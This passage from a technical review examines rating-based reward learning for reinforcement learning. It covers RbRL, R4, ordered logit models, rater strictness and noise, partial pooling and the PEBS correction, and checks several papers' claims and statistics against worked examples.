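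In RbRL, the slope for two neighbouring classes is k times their combined width. RbRL therefore matches the simple version when every pair of neighbours has the same combined width, for example when all classes are equally wide. Otherwise it is a stereotype model, in which each category has a score that multiplies the predictor. *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2026) gives the general form of this model with fixed scores. In RbRL, the score of class i is B_i + B_{i+1}, which is twice the midpoint of the class, and it changes whenever new counts or new predicted returns move the boundaries.

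Ordered logit is a cumulative model, in which a single noisy reward falls into one of several intervals. An adjacent-category logit can instead be interpreted as a model in which each category has its own score plus independent noise, and the rater picks the category with the highest total. *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* also derives this interpretation.

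With two classes, the log-odds of "good" against "bad" are k(R − B_1), so RbRL's model is ordinary logistic regression, which is the same as ordered logit with one cutpoint and a noise scale of 1/k. RbRL then differs only in rescaling the returns and setting the boundary from the rating counts.

### Where each class is most likely

For example, with three equally wide classes (boundaries at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1) and k = 10, a segment with R = 0.5 has exponents of −0.83, 0.28 and −0.83, so the middle class gets a probability of 0.60. The table shows the probabilities along the whole scale.

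| R | Lowest class | Middle class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.901 | 0.098 | 0.001 |
| 1/6 | 0.746 | 0.246 | 0.009 |
| 1/3 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.051 |
| 1/2 | 0.199 | 0.603 | 0.199 |
| 2/3 | 0.051 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| 5/6 | 0.009 | 0.246 | 0.746 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.098 | 0.901 |

White and colleagues state that Q(i) is highest when R is at the midpoint of class i and falls steadily on either side. In the table, however, the lowest class is most probable at R = 0, not at its midpoint of 1/6, and the highest class is likewise not most probable at its midpoint. The claim is true of the formula's numerator, but the denominator also changes with R. The claim also fails for the settings of the paper's own illustration, five equal classes and k = 30, where the formula gives the lowest class a probability of 0.92 at R = 0 and 0.76 at its midpoint.

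For a class in the middle of the scale, the claim is nearly right when the intervals are equally wide but can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose 80% of the ratings are "bad", 10% "ok" and 10% "good", and the predicted returns are spread evenly, so that the inner boundaries are 0.8 and 0.9. With k = 10, the probability of "ok" is 0.39 at 0.85, the midpoint of its interval, but it peaks at about 0.95, inside the interval for "good", where it is 0.42. The property that White and colleagues mainly wanted still holds, because "good" is more likely than "ok" at 0.95.

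With the class boundaries held fixed, the derivative of the loss with respect to R is 2k(m̄ − m), where m̄ is the average class midpoint that the model predicts and m is the midpoint of the class the segment received. For a segment in the lowest class, m̄ is always larger than m, so training keeps pushing the segment's return towards 0 and never settles at the class midpoint. If many people rate the same segment, training settles where the predicted average midpoint equals the observed average. With equal class widths, this ranks segments by their average rating. RbRL would therefore place the consistent item A above the better but more variable item B, as the all-threshold loss does.

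The number of classes also matters more than in ordered logit. Merging the two lower classes in the example, which leaves one boundary at 2/3, lowers the top class's probability at R = 0.5 from 0.20 to 0.16. In ordered logit, merging two categories does not change the other probabilities. Adding classes without changing k also makes the assumed rater less precise. With n classes of equal width, the log-odds between two neighbouring classes change by 2k/n² as R moves across the width of one class, so going from three classes to six cuts that change to a quarter.

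### The experiments of 2024

White and colleagues first tested RbRL with a program in place of human raters. The program rated segments by their true reward in the simulator, with class boundaries at equal steps. It also made error-free comparisons for the competing method, which learns from comparisons instead of ratings. The program gave 1,000 labels on Walker, a two-legged robot, and 2,000 on the four-legged Quadruped. More classes helped on Walker, where RbRL beat the competing method with five or six classes. On Quadruped, RbRL beat it with two or three classes, but performed worse as the number of classes grew. White and colleagues suspected that this drop came from the evenly spaced boundaries, which they had not tuned.

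One of the paper's authors then rated clips of Cheetah, a running robot, on scales of two to eight classes, with three training runs for each scale. Scales of three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. The paper's explanation is that a person can attach a clear meaning to each of a few classes but not to each of many. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single rater who knew the purpose of the experiment.

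The main study had 20 participants without expertise in the tasks. Seven worked with Cheetah, seven with Swimmer and six with Hopper, a one-legged robot they were to teach to do a backflip. Each participant spent 30 minutes rating clips of one to two seconds and another 30 minutes comparing pairs of such clips, in random order. The rating scale had only two classes, so the study tested logistic regression on good-or-bad labels and did not test how well the formula handles a longer scale.

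Policies trained on ratings did as well as or better than those trained on comparisons. On Cheetah the two were about equal, partly because one participant's ratings produced a very poor policy. White and colleagues also plot results for the three best participants in each task. Ratings did clearly better there, but the comparison is weak because participants were chosen by their results. One author also did better with ratings than with comparisons, in one run per task. For the backflip, the evidence is White and colleagues' own judgement of videos of the best policies. The paper gives standard errors for the main results but no significance tests.

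### Is rating quicker than comparing?

Participants gave 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. The gap was widest on Cheetah, where many pairs of clips looked alike and a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating. Participants also found comparing more demanding and more discouraging, and felt they did better when rating. They were evenly split on which they liked more.

Participants got through more clips per minute when comparing (about 17) than when rating (about 14), because each comparison involves two clips. The ratings were quick partly because participants chose only between good and bad, and such a rating carries at most one bit of information, the same as a comparison.

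Most other studies find no such advantage for ratings, and several find the opposite. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) tested seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 workers per task, and comparing was faster than giving a numeric score in all seven. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026) measured 10.7 seconds per comparison of paintings and 27.3 seconds per rating, but had only five participants. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant difference. Its ratings took about 10 seconds, much of it spent reading the captions.

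In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), another study of paintings, the 15 annotators' median times ranged from 12 to 46 seconds per rating and from 21 to 28 seconds per comparison. The software made them look at each painting for at least five seconds and each pair for at least ten, which may have slowed the comparisons.

These results are consistent with each other if the time a judgement takes is the time to view the material plus the time to decide on an answer. Rating a short clip as one of two classes takes little thought, so viewing one clip instead of two saves time. Choosing a number for a painting on a long scale may take more thought than choosing between two paintings. This explanation is a guess, because no study here varied the length of the scale and the length of the material separately.

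To choose between comparisons and numeric scores, a developer would need to measure both the time each judgement takes and how noisy it is. White and colleagues measured only the time. Shah and colleagues prove that, under their models, the error in the estimated qualities shrinks at the same rate for both kinds of feedback as the number of judgements grows. The errors differ only by a constant factor, which depends on how noisy a single judgement is.

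### Later changes to RbRL

Several papers from 2025 tried to fix RbRL. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) made the most substantial fix. Luu and colleagues replaced the human rater with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that takes images and text, and traced unstable training to two causes. Early in training nearly every segment is bad, so some batches contain a single class and the counting rule has nothing to separate. Gemini also mislabels some segments. To correct the imbalance, they drew every class into each batch and gave rare classes more weight.

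One way to handle wrong labels is to replace cross-entropy with the mean absolute error between the predicted probabilities and the label. Since the probabilities add up to 1, this loss equals 2(1 − Q(c)) for a segment with rating c, where Q(c) is the predicted probability of that rating. The loss is at most 2, whereas the cross-entropy loss, −log Q(c), has no upper limit. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by 2Q(c), so if the model gives a rating a 1% chance, the gradient is a fiftieth as large as under cross-entropy. This reduces the effect of wrong labels on the reward model, but it also slows the correction of a reward that is badly wrong.

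The new loss brought the largest improvement over the original RbRL. On six of seven simulated tasks, the full method beat all competitors, including one that used the same number of queries to ask Gemini for comparisons. The method did worse with four rating classes than with two or three, which Luu and colleagues attribute to less consistent ratings from Gemini.

Rose, White and colleagues (2025) used simulated ratings to tune k and the usual neural network settings in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a work in progress. They recommend a k near 1, which is surprisingly small. With six equal classes and k = 1, the segment with the highest return has a 22% chance of the top rating, compared with 17% for random guessing. Even so, on Walker with six classes, the final score stayed between 912 and 931 as k went from 0.1 to 10, so the policy evidently did not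 need realistic rating probabilities there. It may need only a reward that points in the right direction, which the gradient supplies even when k is far too low.

Rose and colleagues also propose an alternative formula, which replaces the product of the two brackets with the squared distance from R to the midpoint of the class. The squared term cancels here too, and the two formulas are identical when the classes are equally wide. With unequal classes, the alternative loses a useful property of the original, which is that the more likely rating switches at the class boundary. If the boundaries are 0, 0.8 and 1, the midpoints are 0.4 and 0.9, so the switch happens at 0.65 instead of 0.8.

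In *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, Wu, White and colleagues (2025) add a squared-error term to the cross-entropy loss and learn a weight for each term. They argue that cross-entropy ignores the order of the classes and treats a 3 as no closer to a 4 than to a 1. RbRL's loss does account for the order, through Q, though cross-entropy would ignore it if each class had its own unrelated score. In the three-class example, a segment with R = 0 has a loss of 2.3 if its rating is the middle class and 6.8 if it is the highest. The combined loss did better than RbRL on six simulated tasks, so the extra term may help for another reason.

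Another paper from the same group, *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025), changes how the policy is trained but not the reward model. It adds a term meant to push the policy away from low-rated segments, most strongly from the worst. The average score rose in 22 of 24 combinations of task and number of classes. The largest gain, 226% on Quadruped with five classes, is doubtful because the reported mean and standard error are identical to those for Walker with four classes, which looks like a copying error. The scores for plain RbRL in the same table follow the same pattern as in 2024. As the number of classes goes from three to six, they rise from 633 to 798 on Walker and fall from 454 to 200 on Quadruped.

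### R4: learning from ranks

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, drop the boundaries altogether. Their method, R4, draws one stretch of behaviour from each rating class, predicts the returns and ranks them from 0 for the lowest to n − 1 for the highest. If the reward model is right, each rank equals the rating. The loss is the average squared difference:

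L = (1/n) Σ (rank − rating)²

If the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. An ordinary rank stays constant until two returns cross and then jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which change smoothly with the returns. For returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, and the soft ranks in the paper's illustration are 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

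The theory behind R4 assumes that a true reward function exists, that the reward model can represent it and that people rate without error. Each class then covers its own range of true returns. If the soft ranks also equal the ordinary ranks, the loss is zero for exactly those reward functions that place every item in a higher class above every item in a lower one. Kharyal and colleagues call this set of solutions complete, because it includes every reward function that could be the true one, and minimal, because the ratings can't narrow it further. A second theorem allows small errors in the soft ranks. With three classes the tolerance is 0.45. The errors in the illustration exceed this, but the paper shows that weaker smoothing reproduces the ordinary ranks in most cases.

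The guarantee is correct but easy to satisfy. A loss that counts the pairs from different classes that the reward model puts in the wrong order would also satisfy it, since that count is zero for the same reward functions. If the soft ranks are exact, R4's loss depends only on the order of the returns, so R4 in effect reduces ratings to comparisons between classes and discards the rest of their information. The loss then doesn't determine how far "good" lies above "neutral", or where on the reward scale "bad" ends.

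Kharyal and colleagues also prove that the true reward does not, in general, minimise the RbRL loss. Their proof repeats the claim that RbRL pulls every return towards the midpoint of its class, which is false for the end classes, but the conclusion still holds. With fixed boundaries, the loss for a segment with a single rating is lowest at one particular return or at the end of the scale. Minimising the loss therefore pushes segments with the same rating towards the same return, even if their true returns differ. Ordered logit has the same tendency, since a rating of 4 pulls the reward towards the midpoint of its interval. This is a weakness only if raters never err. When several people rate the same segment and some say "ok" while others say "good", their disagreement shows that the segment lies near the border, and a model that allows for noise in the ratings can use that information.

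For noisy ratings, the paper's appendix shows that the best predicted rank for an item is its expected rating. R4 therefore recovers the true order if better items get higher ratings on average. Items A and B violate that condition even though the raters are careful and well-meaning, so R4 too would put them in the wrong order.

### How well R4 works

Kharyal and colleagues first trained both kinds of reward model on fixed sets of simulated ratings, with five runs per task. They then repeated the comparison with ratings from eight people. Seven rated clips of Reacher, a robot arm, and six rated clips of Hopper. Each person supplied 100 training ratings per task and chose how many classes to use. The table gives the average final returns (higher is better) and the p-values for the final return and for the area under the learning curve, which is larger when learning is faster.

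| Ratings | Task | R4 | RbRL | p, final return | p, area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Reacher | −19.9 | −39.1 | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Simulated | Inverted Double Pendulum | 9,212 | 8,486 | 0.311 | 0.002 |
| Simulated | Half Cheetah | 3,638 | 1,746 | 0.067 | 0.015 |
| Human | Reacher | −27.7 | −44.6 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Human | Hopper | 1,410 | 724 | 0.006 | 0.001 |

R4 has the better average in every row. The paper reports that, with simulated ratings, R4 was significantly better (p < 0.03) on every task in speed or final return. The Reacher values do not support that, and only three of the six tests with simulated ratings have p-values below 0.05. The results with human ratings are stronger, and they matter more because real raters violate the assumption that ratings are noise-free.

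R4 also performed well when Kharyal and colleagues deliberately moved some simulated ratings to a neighbouring class. On the pendulum task, it did about as well with 80% of the ratings altered as RbRL did with 10%. R4 is probably more vulnerable to errors in classes with very few members. Some participants gave a certain rating only once, and because R4 draws one item from every class, that item appears in every draw, so one mistaken rating could have a large influence.

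Kharyal and colleagues also ran experiments in which a simulated rater gave feedback while the policy was learning. They compared R4 with RbRL and three methods that learn from comparisons, on six tasks with five runs each. Because they tested R4 against four methods on each task, they lowered the significance threshold to 0.0125. R4's final return was significantly higher than that of all four methods on four tasks. On the two Quadruped tasks, it was not significantly higher than RbRL's, and on one of them RbRL's average was slightly higher, at 467 to R4's 451.

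These p-values are probably too small. They match the published means and standard deviations only if each method had about 50 observations, which suggests that the tests counted several episodes from each run as independent. The p-values for the area under the learning curve are consistent with five observations per method. By that measure, the paper reports faster learning than all four competitors on three tasks, but in its tables only Humanoid-stand has p-values below the 0.0125 threshold against all four.

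Every method received the same amount of feedback, with one rated clip counted as equal to one compared pair. This favours comparisons because a person would have to watch twice as many clips to make them, but each rating can carry more information. On the Walker-walk task, the simulated rater sorted early clips into 16 classes without error, which can convey up to four bits per rating, while a comparison conveys at most one. People could hardly sort clips that finely, so the rating method's lead over comparison methods would probably shrink with human feedback. The human study did not test this, because nobody in it made comparisons.

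For the same reason, its workload scores cannot show that rating is easier than comparing. Participants rated their overall workload at a low 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but the first three participants never received the questionnaire.

Neither White and colleagues nor Kharyal and colleagues tested a standard ordered logit. The 2024 paper compares RbRL only with learning from comparisons, and RbRL is the only other method that learns from ratings in the R4 experiments. R4's lead is therefore not evidence against threshold models in general. RbRL may do worse because of its rescaling, its counted boundaries or its hand-set k, and Luu and colleagues improved it a good deal while keeping the same formula for Q. A fair test would be easy to run. It would keep the network, the ratings and the policy training, and replace only the loss with an ordered logit whose cutpoints are learned.

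## What if raters use the scale differently?

An ordered logit with learned cutpoints would still assume that all raters share the same cutpoints. The eight people who rated robot clips for Kharyal and colleagues chose their own scales, which had between 4 and 12 categories. The fourth category was the top of the shortest scale but only a third of the way up the longest. Kharyal and colleagues trained separate reward models for each person, so they did not have to reconcile the scales. A developer with a thousand raters and a few dozen ratings from each has to pool the ratings and then separate the raters' scoring habits from the quality of the answers.

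People's habits in using a rating scale can be quite regular. *VetScore* (2026) had students and practitioners score how harmful the claims in answers to veterinary questions could be, and fitted separate thresholds for each person. The thresholds differed substantially, but the researchers concluded that people were using the scale in different ways rather than scoring inconsistently. Stable differences like these are called rater effects.

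### Strictness, stretching and noise

Write b_jk for rater j's kth cutpoint and b_k for the typical rater's. Strictness is a number d_j that moves all of a rater's cutpoints together:

b_jk = b_k + d_j

A typical rater with cutpoints of −2, −0.5, 0.8 and 2.2 gives the answer with r = 1 an average rating of 3.55. A strict rater with d_j = 1 has cutpoints of −1, 0.5, 1.8 and 3.2 and gives the same answer an average of 2.91, which is what the typical rater gives an answer with r = 0. The typical rater gives a worse answer, with r = 0.5, an average of 3.24. If the strict rater scores the better answer and the typical rater scores the worse one, the worse answer will look better on average.

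Researchers who study exams usually add a term for the rater's severity to an adjacent-category logit model, the family that includes RbRL. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) credits the standard version, the many-facet Rasch model, to Linacre in 1989. In this model, the log-odds of a category against the one below it equal the quality of the work minus the rater's severity, the task's difficulty and a threshold for that category. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies a similar formula to people and language models that rated summaries.

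Some raters avoid the ends of the scale and others favour them. A factor c_j that stretches or compresses the cutpoints can represent this:

b_jk = c_j b_k + d_j

A rater with c_j = 2 needs a much better answer before giving a 5 and a much worse one before giving a 1. Eckes and Jin (2021) found that this tendency to avoid the extremes was only moderately correlated with severity in one study of exam raters and uncorrelated in another. They also found that it affected how the examinees ranked.

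Raters can also differ in how noisy they are. *Bayesian Nonparametric Models for Multiple Raters* (2024) gives an ordered probit in which every rater has a shift and a noise scale s_j. With logistic noise and the cutpoints above, the formula becomes

P(rating ≤ k) = F((b_jk − r)/s_j)

The table compares five raters who each score two answers, one with r = 1 and one with r = −1. The last column is based on the assumption that a noisy rater is as noisy when comparing answers as when scoring them.

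| Rater | Average rating, r = 1 | Average rating, r = −1 | Chance of a 1 or 5 when r = 1 | Chance of preferring the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 3.55 | 2.29 | 28% | 88% |
| Strict (d = 1) | 2.91 | 1.75 | 22% | 88% |
| Avoids extremes (c = 2) | 3.26 | 2.53 | 4% | 88% |
| Favours extremes (c = 0.5) | 3.78 | 2.13 | 59% | 88% |
| Noisy (s = 2) | 3.38 | 2.52 | 54% | 73% |

The noisy rater and the one who avoids extremes have similar averages for each answer, so it would be hard to tell them apart from averages alone. But their use of 1s and 5s is very different, and so are their comparisons.

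Market researchers had the same problem in customer surveys, where some people use only the middle of the scale and others only one end. In *Overcoming scale usage heterogeneity*, Rossi, Gilula and Allenby (2001) gave each person a shift and a stretch. *rscaleUsage*, a program that fits the model, uses the same cutpoints for everybody and adjusts each person's unobserved answers, which equal the average for the question, plus the person's shift, plus the person's stretch multiplied by an individual deviation. Rossi and colleagues found that the adjusted ratings followed actual purchases more closely than the unadjusted ones did. The program's documentation warns against using it for surveys with few questions, because a person's answers are the only evidence of how that person uses the scale.

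A shift and a stretch cannot describe every rater. Two people may agree about what deserves a 1, a 2 or a 3 while one of them reserves the 5 for perfection. The most flexible approach gives each rater four free cutpoints. It goes back to Fumiko Samejima's 1969 graded response model, in which every test question has its own cutpoints and slope. Replacing the questions with raters turns that model into one of personal rating scales. Valen Johnson used personal cutpoints in 1996 for essays that several people had graded.

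### Why separate cutpoints overfit

Free cutpoints need a lot of data. Suppose someone has rated five answers, all with r = 1. Even if this person is a typical rater, the chance that the five ratings cover all five categories is 1.5%. If any category is empty, maximum likelihood fails to give four usable cutpoints. With 20 ratings, the chance of an empty category is still about 42%.

Estimating only a shift for each rater is easier, but it still takes more than a few ratings. If the developer already knows the rewards, they can estimate a typical rater's shift from n ratings of such answers with a standard error of about 1.79/√n, or 0.80 for five ratings. If the true shifts vary across raters with a standard deviation of 0.5, assuming that nobody has a shift gives a typical error of 0.5, which is smaller than the error from five ratings. Estimating a rater's shift from their own ratings becomes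 more accurate than assuming no shift only with 13 or more ratings.

Partial pooling is a compromise. The developer assumes that the shifts come from a common distribution, such as a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², and estimates τ² from all the raters together. This is a hierarchical prior. If V is the squared standard error of a rater's own estimate, the pooled estimate is

d_pooled = w × d_own, with w = τ²/(τ² + V)

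The rest of the weight goes to the average of all raters, which is zero here. The table shows the typical error for each approach when τ = 0.5.

| Ratings from this rater | Weight on own data | Error, own data only | Error, no rater effects | Error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The same idea works for whole sets of cutpoints. Marquardt and Pemstein (2017), in *IRT models for expert-coded panel data*, studied 1,048 experts who rated countries from 1 to 5 for freedom from political killings. In one of their models, each expert's cutpoints vary around the average for experts on the same country, and those averages vary around the average for all experts. When an expert's ratings provide little information about a cutpoint, its estimate stays near the average for experts on that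 country. Marquardt and Pemstein set the standard deviations at both levels to 0.25 by hand and call the choice somewhat arbitrary.

Pooling cutpoints is harder than pooling shifts because cutpoints must stay in order. *Ordinal regression for meta-analysis of test accuracy* (2025), which pools cutpoints across medical studies instead of raters, warns that placing a distribution directly on the cutpoints distorts the pooled average. It instead chooses a reference point on the latent scale, computes each study's category probabilities there, and pools those. Any set of positive probabilities that add up to 1 corresponds to one correctly ordered set of cutpoints. For a neural reward model, it may be simpler to pool the free parameters a_k from the exponential method, with a penalty that grows as a rater's values move away from the average. The cutpoints then stay in order automatically.

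Marquardt and Pemstein also ran simulations to compare shifts with personal cutpoints. Personal cutpoints generally worked better when the experts differed relatively little in scale use and reliability, and shifts worked better when they differed a lot. When the experts did not differ, both did about as well as simple averages, so including unnecessary rater effects does little harm. On the real ratings, the estimates from their six models had correlations between 0.89 and 0.99.

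Partial pooling also generally improves predictions in a related model that ignores the order of the categories and estimates how often each rater confuses one category with another (*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, 2020).

### A strict rater or a bad answer?

A rater effect is useful only if we can distinguish it from the reward in the data. Under ordered logit with a shift, the chance of a rating of k or lower is F(b_k + d_j − r_i), where d_j is the shift for rater j and r_i is the reward of answer i. Suppose one person rates only answers that nobody else rates. Raising this person's d_j by 1 and the rewards of all those answers by 1 changes no probability, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the person is strict or the answers are bad.

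Having several people rate the same answers helps distinguish a strict rater from bad answers. If others rate the same answers higher, the difference must come from the people. Marquardt and Pemstein call this overlap "bridging". The experts in their data rated about two countries each on average, which Marquardt and Pemstein suspected was too few to correct fully for differences in scale use. A neural reward model gives similar answers similar rewards, so two people who rate similar answers are partly comparable even if they rated none of the same answers. Randomly assigning answers to raters also helps. Neither helps much if each person writes their own prompts and some people's prompts are harder.

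Even when raters score the same items, a low score could reflect either strictness or real dislike. Suppose rater j values answer i at r_i + u_ij, where u_ij is a personal liking. If a rater dislikes every answer equally, u_ij is the same negative number throughout and enters the formula exactly as strictness does, so no set of ratings can distinguish the two. A rater who dislikes only long answers gives the low scores to those answers, which a single shift cannot explain.

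The same person's comparisons can then show whether the dislike is real. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a constant u_j in a rater's valuations cancels:

(r_A + u_j) − (r_B + u_j) = r_A − r_B

Cutpoints do not appear in the formula, so the strict rater in the first table prefers the better answer exactly as often as the typical rater does, despite scoring both answers lower. A rater who gives long answers low scores and also picks the shorter answer unusually often actually dislikes length. If the rater's comparisons look like everyone else's, the low scores more likely come from a tougher standard for long answers. Training one reward model on both ratings and comparisons through a joint likelihood could help distinguish these cases.

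Differences in noise do not cancel. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models the probability that a worker prefers A to B as σ(β(r_A − r_B)), where β is 1 for an ideal worker, 0 for one who clicks at random and −1 for one who deliberately reverses their answers. The noisy rater in the table has a β of 0.5. The data determine only the product of β and the reward gap, so the method must fix the scale of the rewards by convention.

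A uniform dislike cancels out in comparisons, so detecting it requires other evidence, such as whether the person stops using the product. The purchases in Rossi and colleagues' study were evidence of this kind.

### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers can measure strictness directly. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) uses an example from the economist Amartya Sen. The Indian state of Kerala has the country's highest literacy and longevity but also its highest rate of self-reported illness. Bihar, with poor medical facilities and low longevity, is among the states that report the least illness. People in the United States report even more illness than people in Kerala. Anyone who took these reports at face value would think Bihar was the healthiest of the three.

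King and colleagues ask respondents to rate themselves and several imaginary people, usually five to seven, on the same scale. In one set of these vignettes, everybody lacks clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who is about to win on the issue, while Moses cannot vote and suffers in silence. Respondents rate how much say each person has in getting the government to act. Since everyone rates the same vignettes, differences in their ratings reveal differences in how they use the scale.

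The method makes two assumptions. Response consistency means people use the categories the same way for the vignettes as for themselves. Vignette equivalence means everybody perceives the situation in a vignette the same way, apart from random error.

A developer could ask every rater to score the same 20 answers, called anchors, mixed in with new ones. If the anchors' rewards are known, the developer could estimate a typical rater's shift with a standard error of about 0.4. Raters might recognise the anchors as a test and score them more carefully, which would violate response consistency. If the anchors concerned a topic like abortion, a low score could reflect honest disagreement rather than strictness, which would violate vignette equivalence. Good anchors are answers whose quality people agree on, such as a correct proof and one with an obvious error. This limits the method, because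 a rater may be strict about proofs and lenient about political essays.

### When nothing is known about the raters

The hardest case is one rating per person and no knowledge of how anyone uses the scale. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, consider two reviewers who each score one of two items, assigned at random. A reviewer's score is an unknown function of the item's true value. The function can have any shape as long as it always rises with the value, and an adversary may choose it. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule for picking the better item, including picking the one with the higher score, can beat a coin toss in every such case.

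A randomised rule can still make use of scores from raters who use the scale differently. Wang and Shah choose the item with the higher score with probability (1 + w)/2, where w is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the gap between the scores, for example w = gap/(1 + gap).

Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better item 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, while a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. If the lenient reviewer gets the better item, it scores 0.9 and the worse one scores 0.1, so the better item is ahead by 0.8. If the strict reviewer gets it, it scores 0.3 and the worse one scores 0.7, so the better item is behind by 0.4. Always choosing the higher score is therefore right half the time. The randomised rule is right with probability 0.72 in the first case and 0.36 in the second, an average of 54%. It does better because each reviewer would score the better item higher,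 so if one assignment of reviewers puts the worse item ahead, the other must put the better item ahead by a larger gap.

The result contradicts the common belief that, without assumptions about the raters, only the order of each person's scores is informative. In practice, the advantage can be tiny. The result also requires scores to rise strictly with an item's value, and five-point ratings don't, because two items of different value can both get a 4. If each reviewer would score the two items equally, the rule is right exactly half the time.

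Wang and Shah also warn about correcting for differences between raters, quoting John Langford, programme chair of the ICML machine learning conference in 2012, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and generally found it "significantly harmful". They argue that simple corrections misdescribe how people use a scale and that there are often too few ratings to estimate them. Giving each rater their own cutpoints answers the first objection on a five-point scale, because four cutpoints can represent any rule that never gives a better item a lower rating. Partial pooling reduces the second problem, but it assumes that raters resemble one another, and an adversary would violate that assumption.

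### PEBS: a slope and an offset for each rater

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested partial pooling on ratings of chatbot answers. PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, where "empirical Bayes" means estimating the spread of the rater effects from the data. The main test used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with several language models, scored the answers from 0 to 100 and compared them.

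Raj first trained an ordinary reward model on everyone's comparisons. Then, for each of 1,394 people with at least six scores, Raj fitted a straight line from the model's reward to the person's score:

score = α_j r + β_j + error

The slope α_j is the number of points rater j's score rises per unit of reward, and the offset β_j is the score rater j gives an answer with zero reward. PEBS then pulls each slope and offset towards the average for all raters, using the weight formula from partial pooling. The table gives the root-mean-square error on held-out scores, in points.

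| Correction | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One line for everybody | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with partial pooling (PEBS) | 23.33 |

PEBS has 8.6% less error than the common line. Pooling only the offsets reduces the error by 7.5%, and pooling only the slopes reduces it by 0.7%. The gain from offsets appears even when Raj shuffles the rewards to remove their information, so most of the improvement comes from knowing how high a person usually scores. The remaining error is large because the offsets vary between people with a standard deviation of only about 11 points, while individual scores scatter around the common line with a standard deviation of 23.5.

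The offsets may reflect more than strictness. PRISM participants held their own conversations, and a reward model trained on comparisons can add an arbitrary constant to its scores for each prompt. An offset will partly absorb these constants, along with any difference in how well the models handled a person's topics. Consistent with this, the gain fell to 5.9% when Raj held out whole conversations instead of random scores. On that test, P-GenRM, a method that groups people into learned types, did better, with 8.1%.

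On average, PEBS needs about five ratings from a person to beat the common line, while separate lines without pooling need about 20. With around three ratings, PEBS does worse than the common line. Partial pooling with the right weights should never do worse on average, so three ratings are probably too few to set the weights well. Even with all the data, the predictions got worse for 28% of raters. In theory, many of these should be people close to the average, for whom the common line was already about right and a personal correction mostly adds noise.

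The model picked the answer that a person preferred 68.34% of the time both before and after the correction. A change was unlikely because adding an offset to all of one person's predicted scores and multiplying them by a positive slope leaves their order unchanged, and only one rater had a negative slope, which was close to zero. The Bradley-Terry loss on held-out comparisons improved by 5.7%, but hardly at all for the median pair. Raj attributes the gain to a minority of raters with unusual offsets, but an offset cancels when both answers have the same rater, so the gain must come from the slopes.

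Raj argues that the correction still matters for training a policy, because training depends on the size of the rewards. In one trial, the policy's performance collapsed with uncorrected rewards once it had moved some way from its starting point, but held up with corrected ones. For any single user, though, the offset adds the same amount to every answer, and the slope only changes the reward's strength relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting point, which the developer could adjust without knowing anything about raters.

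The method also lowered the error by 9.7% on PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated harm from 0 to 100. Offsets and slopes contributed differently there than in the earlier results. Correcting either one alone made predictions worse, and predictions improved only when the method corrected both.

PEBS failed on MultiPref, a dataset of preferences on a five-point scale. Raj's formula uses a small pilot sample to forecast the gain, and on four sets of continuous ratings its forecasts were within 0.2 percentage points of the actual gain. For MultiPref it forecast a gain of 18.0%, but the actual gain was 0.5%. Raj's explanation is that the method assumes normally distributed rater effects and a continuous score, and MultiPref has neither. The result is little evidence about five-point ratings of single answers, because MultiPref's labels are graded comparisons.

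The results also reversed on some base models, the language models that Raj turned into reward models. These tests used HelpSteer2, which does not identify its raters, so Raj treated five qualities, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters. When the training used coherence scores, PEBS reduced the error on coherence by 42% with Phi-3-medium but increased it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. The rewards from Llama and Yi varied very little, which makes a slope hard to estimate, though Raj does not claim that this caused the failure. When the training used verbosity scores instead, PEBS reduced the error on coherence by 42–43% with every model. These reversals are a reason to check the method on each new reward model, but they do not concern differences between people. On PRISM and PluriHarms, PEBS reduced the error with all three reward models that Raj tried,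 including a small Llama.

PEBS is a linear correction, not a threshold model. It treats the step from 40 to 50 as equal to the step from 80 to 90, has no cutpoints and can predict a score above 100. Raj fits the lines after the reward model is trained, so the model learns nothing from the ratings. An ordered logit with rater effects would estimate the rewards and the cutpoints together, so a strict rater's 2 could count as evidence of a decent answer. Raj suggests other distributions for ordinal data but does not test a threshold model.

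### When standards drift

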